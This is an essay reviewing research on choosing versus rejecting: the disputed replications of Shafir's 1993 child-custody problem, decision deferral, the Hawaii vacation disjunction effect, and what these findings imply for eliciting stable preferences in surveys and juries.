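Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, welcomed the new experiments but disputed what they prove. Shafir and Cheek had updated only one of the eight problems, and because the 1993 ratings no longer exist, nobody can measure how far opinions of the parents have moved. The 2022 ratings show how people saw the attributes that year, but the claim that people saw them differently in 1993 depends on Shafir and Cheek's account of the pilot test.

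The 1993 article reported one check of this, which Chandrashekar and Feldman quote. For every problem, at least 85% of a separate group of 26 people picked the enriched option as the one with more reasons both for and against it. Anyone could repeat that check on the old and new materials, and it measures what Shafir's explanation requires more closely than ratings of single attributes do.

Chandrashekar and Feldman also object that Shafir and Cheek did not preregister their rule for selecting attributes. Shafir and Cheek say that the strengths in the first version were rated at least 2.23 and the weaknesses −0.92 or lower. These are exactly the ratings of the mildest strength on the list, light working hours, and the mildest weakness, not being strict about household rules, so the cutoffs may describe the attributes they picked without having guided the selection. But they did preregister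 both experiments, and the effect appeared in the second even though Parent A's income and health were well above neutral. This suggests that the effect does not need a very exact balance.

The replicators' larger worry is that the claim could become impossible to refute. If a successful experiment is taken as evidence for the effect, and a failed one as evidence that people judged the attributes better or worse than the researchers intended, no result can count against it. To avoid this, researchers would have to test the materials before seeing any choices and commit to accepting the result if the materials pass. Shafir and Cheek took a step toward such a test with their surveys, but they have not said what ratings would generally make a pair of options suitable.

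Age alone doesn't explain why the original text failed, either. Chandrashekar and Feldman report that their team has repeated more than 120 classic studies, mostly with little change to the materials, and that over 60% succeeded. One success was a 1997 study by Shafir and two colleagues on how people confuse the face value of money with what it can buy, which held up even though inflation had changed what the dollar amounts were worth. Old materials often still work, then, but opinions about parents may have changed, and researchers have to check that case by case.

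The two sides agree about the custody text itself. Shafir and Cheek ran the original in 2021 and also failed to obtain the 1993 result. They conclude that replicators should sometimes say only that old materials no longer produce the old pattern, "a finding that we find of limited insight by itself". This undervalues the finding. Chandrashekar and Feldman point out that Shafir had described the original pattern as "easy to replicate" in 2018. Anyone who relied on the 1993 article would have had no warning that its best-known problem no longer produced the reported result.

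Shafir and Cheek refer readers to a working paper, *Further exploring choosing versus rejecting*, for their failed replication, several new problems and an updated vacation problem. They say they find roles there for compatibility, accentuation and simple response errors. Chandrashekar and Feldman have asked them to release the data and materials from all their attempts, successful or not. Without those, outsiders cannot tell how many attempts it took to find versions that worked.

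Shafir and Cheek's two successes are strong evidence that the effect can still occur, but weaker evidence that changed attitudes caused the earlier failures, because Shafir and Cheek ran the original text in 2021 and the new versions later, with different people. A more direct test would randomly assign people in the same experiment to the old or the new descriptions, after a separate group had judged which parent in each pair had more reasons both for and against being given custody. If the old Parent B still passed that check, but the percentages choosing and rejecting that parent still added up to about 100, changed attitudes would be a poor explanation for the failures.

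## What the gap means for eliciting stable preferences

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) draws on the custody problem and several other findings to argue that people facing a hard decision look for reasons that would justify one option over the others, to themselves and to other people. In standard theory, people assign a value to each option and choose the highest. The two theories usually predict the same decision, because better options tend to have better reasons behind them. Their predictions differ when something makes reasons easier or harder to find without changing the options. Changing "award" to "deny" does this by altering which of Parent B's features count as reasons. If the reason-based theory is right, other changes should have similar effects. Two of the best-known tests of this involve decisions that people can put off.

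### Putting off a decision

People who need a reason to choose should hesitate when each option is better in some respect. Amos Tversky and Shafir tested this in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) describes one of the experiments. Participants looked through a list of twelve gambles and then saw two of them. They could take one or pay $1 to add a third, drawn at random from the list. Some people saw a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35. Others saw the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14, which gave them an obvious reason to take the $15 gamble. On average, people paid for another gamble 64% of the time when the options conflicted and 40% when one was plainly better.

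People who took the most valuable option would not do this. The $15 gamble was available in both conditions, so the best option in the conflicting pair was at least as good as the best in the other pair, and people who saw the conflicting pair had no more to gain by searching than those who saw the other.

Adding an option can have a similar effect. In another experiment, 80 students had earned $1.50 and could exchange it for a prize. When the only prize was a metal pen worth about $2, 25% kept the money. When they could choose either that pen or a pair of plastic pens, 53% kept it. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) reports that, in a hypothetical purchase, 34% of people would wait when a shop had one music player on sale and 46% when it had two.

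These results have not held up well. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants and concluded that the earlier findings may not be replicable. Simonson had co-written *Reason-based choice* thirty years earlier. Some of the replications used new materials, so outdated materials are a less convincing explanation here than in the custody problem. Conflict may still make people put off decisions in some circumstances, but researchers cannot yet reliably identify those circumstances.

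### The vacation and the exam

The other test had students imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a very cheap vacation in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day. They could buy the vacation, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for one more day. Some students read that they had passed, some that they had failed, and some that they would learn the result only on that extra day. Tversky and Shafir obtained these answers:

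| Exam result | Buy | Turn down | Pay $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students would buy the vacation after passing and most would buy it after failing, but only a third would buy it before they knew the result. Tversky and Shafir argue in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992) that students buy it as a reward after passing and as a consolation after failing. Students who don't know the result have neither reason, even though one of the two is bound to apply. If so, they violate the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954: anyone who would prefer an option whether or not some event happened should also prefer it before finding out.

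The percentages alone do not prove a violation, because different students read each version. Suppose 32% of students would buy whatever the result, 22% would buy only after passing and 25% only after failing. That matches the proportions who bought in the first two rows. The 47% whose decision depends on the result have a good reason to pay $5 and wait. If the remaining 21% split between turning the vacation down and waiting, the third row follows too, without anyone in this example violating the sure-thing principle.

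Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the vacation problem and a related gambling problem with 890 online participants. The vacation effect replicated and was slightly larger, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.30, compared with 0.22 in 1992. The gambling problem asked people who had already played a gamble whether they would play it again, with or without knowing the first outcome. This effect fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and Ziano and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. Some participants answered every version of a problem, which is a better test of inconsistency within a person, and the results were very similar.

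The evidence for reason-based choice is therefore mixed. The vacation result replicates, the gambling and deferral results are doubtful, and the custody effect returned only when Shafir and Cheek changed the parents' descriptions. The evidence no longer supports the view that people normally decide by searching for reasons. Some answers may still depend on which reasons a question brings to mind, and it is unclear what those answers reveal.

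### Is there a ranking to find?

Shafir, Tversky and Paul Slovic argue that people often have no ranking of the options until someone asks for one. They construct a preference while answering, so the question helps to shape it. Shafir contrasts this with vision, which corrects for the viewer's position so that a blackboard looks rectangular from almost any angle. People have no similar mechanism for converting different descriptions of a decision into one standard form. On this view, inconsistent answers are a normal product of how people think, and more care would not necessarily remove them.

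People have to construct a preference when one option is better in one respect and worse in another, and they have no settled view of how much each respect should count. Hardly anyone needs to do this to choose between a chance of winning $15 and an equal chance of winning $14, so the gap between choosing and rejecting does not make every preference arbitrary.

The economist Charles Plott defended a different view in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, feedback and real incentives. Their first answers in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive or confused, but should become more consistent with experience. Noisy rejection, the idea that people simply make more errors when rejecting, is compatible with this view because it assumes a stable preference that the reject question measures less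 accurately than the choose question.

The custody experiment cannot distinguish between them. Its participants had no practice at awarding custody, no feedback and nothing at stake, so Plott would also expect inconsistent answers. A better test is whether the gap closes with experience. It did in Greenacre's study, but flights and rental cars are simple products that people buy repeatedly. Few people ever decide a custody case, and those who do rarely learn what would have happened to the child under the other parent. Even where practice makes answers consistent, people may have learned a rule, such as always asking themselves which option they want, without uncovering a preference they already held.

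### What to ask, and how many people

The two views lead to different advice. If rejecting is merely noisy, so that only 55% keep an option when asked to reject one even though 60% truly prefer it, it is best to ask people to choose and to survey more people. A result of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 85 respondents and about three with 1,000. Adding a rejection question and averaging the two results would make the estimate worse, lowering it from 60% to 57.5%.

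If people weigh strengths and weaknesses differently in the two tasks, collecting more answers to one question will not help find a stable preference. Asking another 10,000 people to award custody would give a very precise estimate of Shafir's 64%, but we would learn nothing about the 45% who left the child with Parent B when denying custody. The average of the two figures isn't necessarily the true preference either, since it just gives equal weight to two ways of asking. It would be more honest to report both figures and say that support for Parent B depends on the question.

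Nobody knows in advance which situation applies, so a cautious researcher would put each question to a separate, randomly assigned group. Asking the same people both questions in quick succession would require fewer participants, but they may remember their first answer and make the second agree with it. For an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy, each group needs about 110 people if the choose–reject sum is 119, and about 1,600 if it is 105. A practice question with an obvious answer, like Chen's certain gain and certain loss, would help show how much of any discrepancy comes from misreading.

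In 1993, Shafir suggested considering rejection, or a mixture of choosing and rejecting, as a way to elicit preferences. He based this on a survey in which 59% of people said they often turn a question about which option to give up into one about which they prefer. Only 14% said they often do the reverse. Choosing therefore seems to be the more habitual way of thinking. If the compatibility account is right, people who are choosing tend to give an option's faults less weight than people who are rejecting do, and asking which option they would reject could bring those faults to their attention.

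The survey can also support the opposite advice. Turning a rejection question into a choice takes an extra step, and someone who loses track halfway will name the wrong option, which could make rejections noisy. People who make the switch successfully are really choosing, so asking them to reject would not achieve what Shafir wanted. The survey also relies on people's descriptions of their own mental habits, which may be poor, but it fits the behaviour of Chen's participants, many of whom began a rejection task by naming the option they wanted.

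Choosing may not always be easier than rejecting. In *Rejecting a Bad Option Feels Like Choosing a Good One*, Perfecto, Galak and colleagues (2017) showed 1,501 people pairs of photographs and asked which woman they would choose, or which they would reject, as a model for an advertising campaign. When both women were attractive, people who were choosing were more confident than people who were rejecting (7.04 versus 6.33 on a nine-point scale). When both were unattractive, people who were rejecting were more confident (6.45 versus 6.05). Greater confidence does not mean greater accuracy, and the effect disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers warned people about it. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that "choose" is the easier question when all the options are bad.

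### The frame can change without the verb

People may decide by rejecting even when a question asks them to choose. Shafir also gave people six lotteries and told some of them to choose five. They treated this as a request to reject one, which makes sense because finding one lottery to leave out is much easier than finding five to keep. Under compatibility, they should then pay more attention to the lotteries' faults. Many people might pick a lottery with a large prize and a large possible loss if they could choose only one, yet leave out that same lottery most often if they had to choose five. Any survey that asks respondents to tick most of the items on a list may have the same problem, even if every question says "choose".

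When people can decide for themselves how many options to keep, that number can depend on whether they are asked to accept or reject. In 1987 Vandra Huber, Margaret Neale and Gregory Northcraft found that more job applicants stayed in consideration when people screened by rejecting than when they screened by accepting. This could happen even if everyone weighed the applicants' qualities identically. Suppose a manager sees three strong applicants, three weak ones and four unremarkable ones. Accepting the strong ones leaves three, while rejecting the weak ones leaves seven. The four unremarkable applicants, who resemble Parent A, remain only when staying in is the default.

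Shoppers may behave similarly. Laran and Wilcox cite a 2000 study by Park, Jun and MacInnis, who proposed that people find it hard to give up options, and so spend more when they remove them than when they select them. An employer or a shop can avoid some of this effect by fixing the number of options to keep, but then the number may push people towards choosing or rejecting.

Asking people to rate each option separately would avoid both verbs, but preferences can also reverse between separate and joint ratings. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe an experiment with two job applicants, both programmers. One had written 70 programs in a specialised language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both applicants would pay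 the more experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one would pay the experienced programmer $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. Hsee and colleagues explain that 70 programs means little without a comparison, whereas a grade is easy to judge alone. Everyone answered with a salary, so keeping the wording constant is not enough to make a preference stable.

### When two answers are not a contradiction

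All this assumes that the two custody questions are equivalent, and a juror might reasonably disagree. Denying someone custody can imply that they are unfit, while awarding it implies only that they are the better choice. A juror could believe, without inconsistency, that Parent B is more likely than Parent A to be an excellent parent and also more likely to be an unfit one, given the travel and the health problems.

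A juror who would both award custody to Parent B and deny it to Parent B has consistent beliefs, but would send the same child to different homes depending on which question the court asked. The objection explains how people might reach conflicting verdicts, but it doesn't show that the conflict is harmless. It is also weaker for the lottery problems, where turning down a bet does not imply that the bet is unfit for anything.

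Even so, small differences in wording can matter. In a conference poster, *Shades of Rejections* (2018), people who "rejected" items later went back to 0.59 of them on average, while people who asked to "look at others" went back to 1.03. "Deny", "cancel", "give up" and "not vote for" may also have different effects, and Shafir's eight problems did not all use the same wording. But not every framing effect should be attributed to imprecise wording. The title of DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, states a result from another area, choices between safe and risky options described as gains or losses.

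Daniel Keys and Barry Schwartz go further in *"Leaky" Rationality* (2007), arguing that the way people make a decision can affect how they experience its outcome, so two decisions with the same objective result may not be equally good for the person who makes them. They compare two employees who each receive $1,100 on the same day. Sally gets a $1,000 bonus and a $100 tax refund, while Erica gets a $100 bonus and a $1,000 refund. Sally has more reason to feel appreciated at work, and it would be odd to call her irrational for spending more on a celebration.

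If every difference in experience counted, however, almost nobody could be inconsistent, because people nearly always remember something about how a question was put. Keys and Schwartz acknowledge this and propose judging a decision by its effects on the person's life and on other people. They treat formal rules such as procedure invariance as approximations for cases where the frame makes little difference to anyone's experience.

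The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky counted a discrepancy as a framing effect only if the people deciding would, on reflection, regard the two problems as effectively the same. Keys and Schwartz point out that researchers have seldom checked whether people do. Deborah Frisch did check in 1993. She gave people both versions of 15 decision problems and later showed them the versions side by side. In 14 of the 15, most of those who had shown the expected effect said that the difference between the two situations justified treating them differently. For example, 67 people would sit through a boring movie if they had paid for it but not if it was free, and only two of them thought they should have treated the cases alike. The test is probably too lenient, because people who had just seen their own inconsistency had a motive to defend it, but it would still be worth running on the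 custody problem.

For a personal decision, it can be reasonable to favour one option when choosing and another when rejecting. Someone who has just been thinking about an ice cream's faults may enjoy it less. But this justifies a reversal only if the effect is large enough to change which flavour is better for that person, and a survey about imaginary ice cream cannot establish that. Researchers who suspect such an effect should word their question to match the decision people will actually face.

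The custody case is different because the decision mainly affects the child. If both forms of the question lead to the same court order, how the decision felt to the juror is no reason to change it, and a juror who would name Parent B both times is making a mistake on one of them. It would not be a mistake if denial had separate consequences, such as a formal finding of unfitness that limited the parent's right to visit. The two questions would then be about different outcomes, and there would be no reason to expect the percentages to add up to 100.
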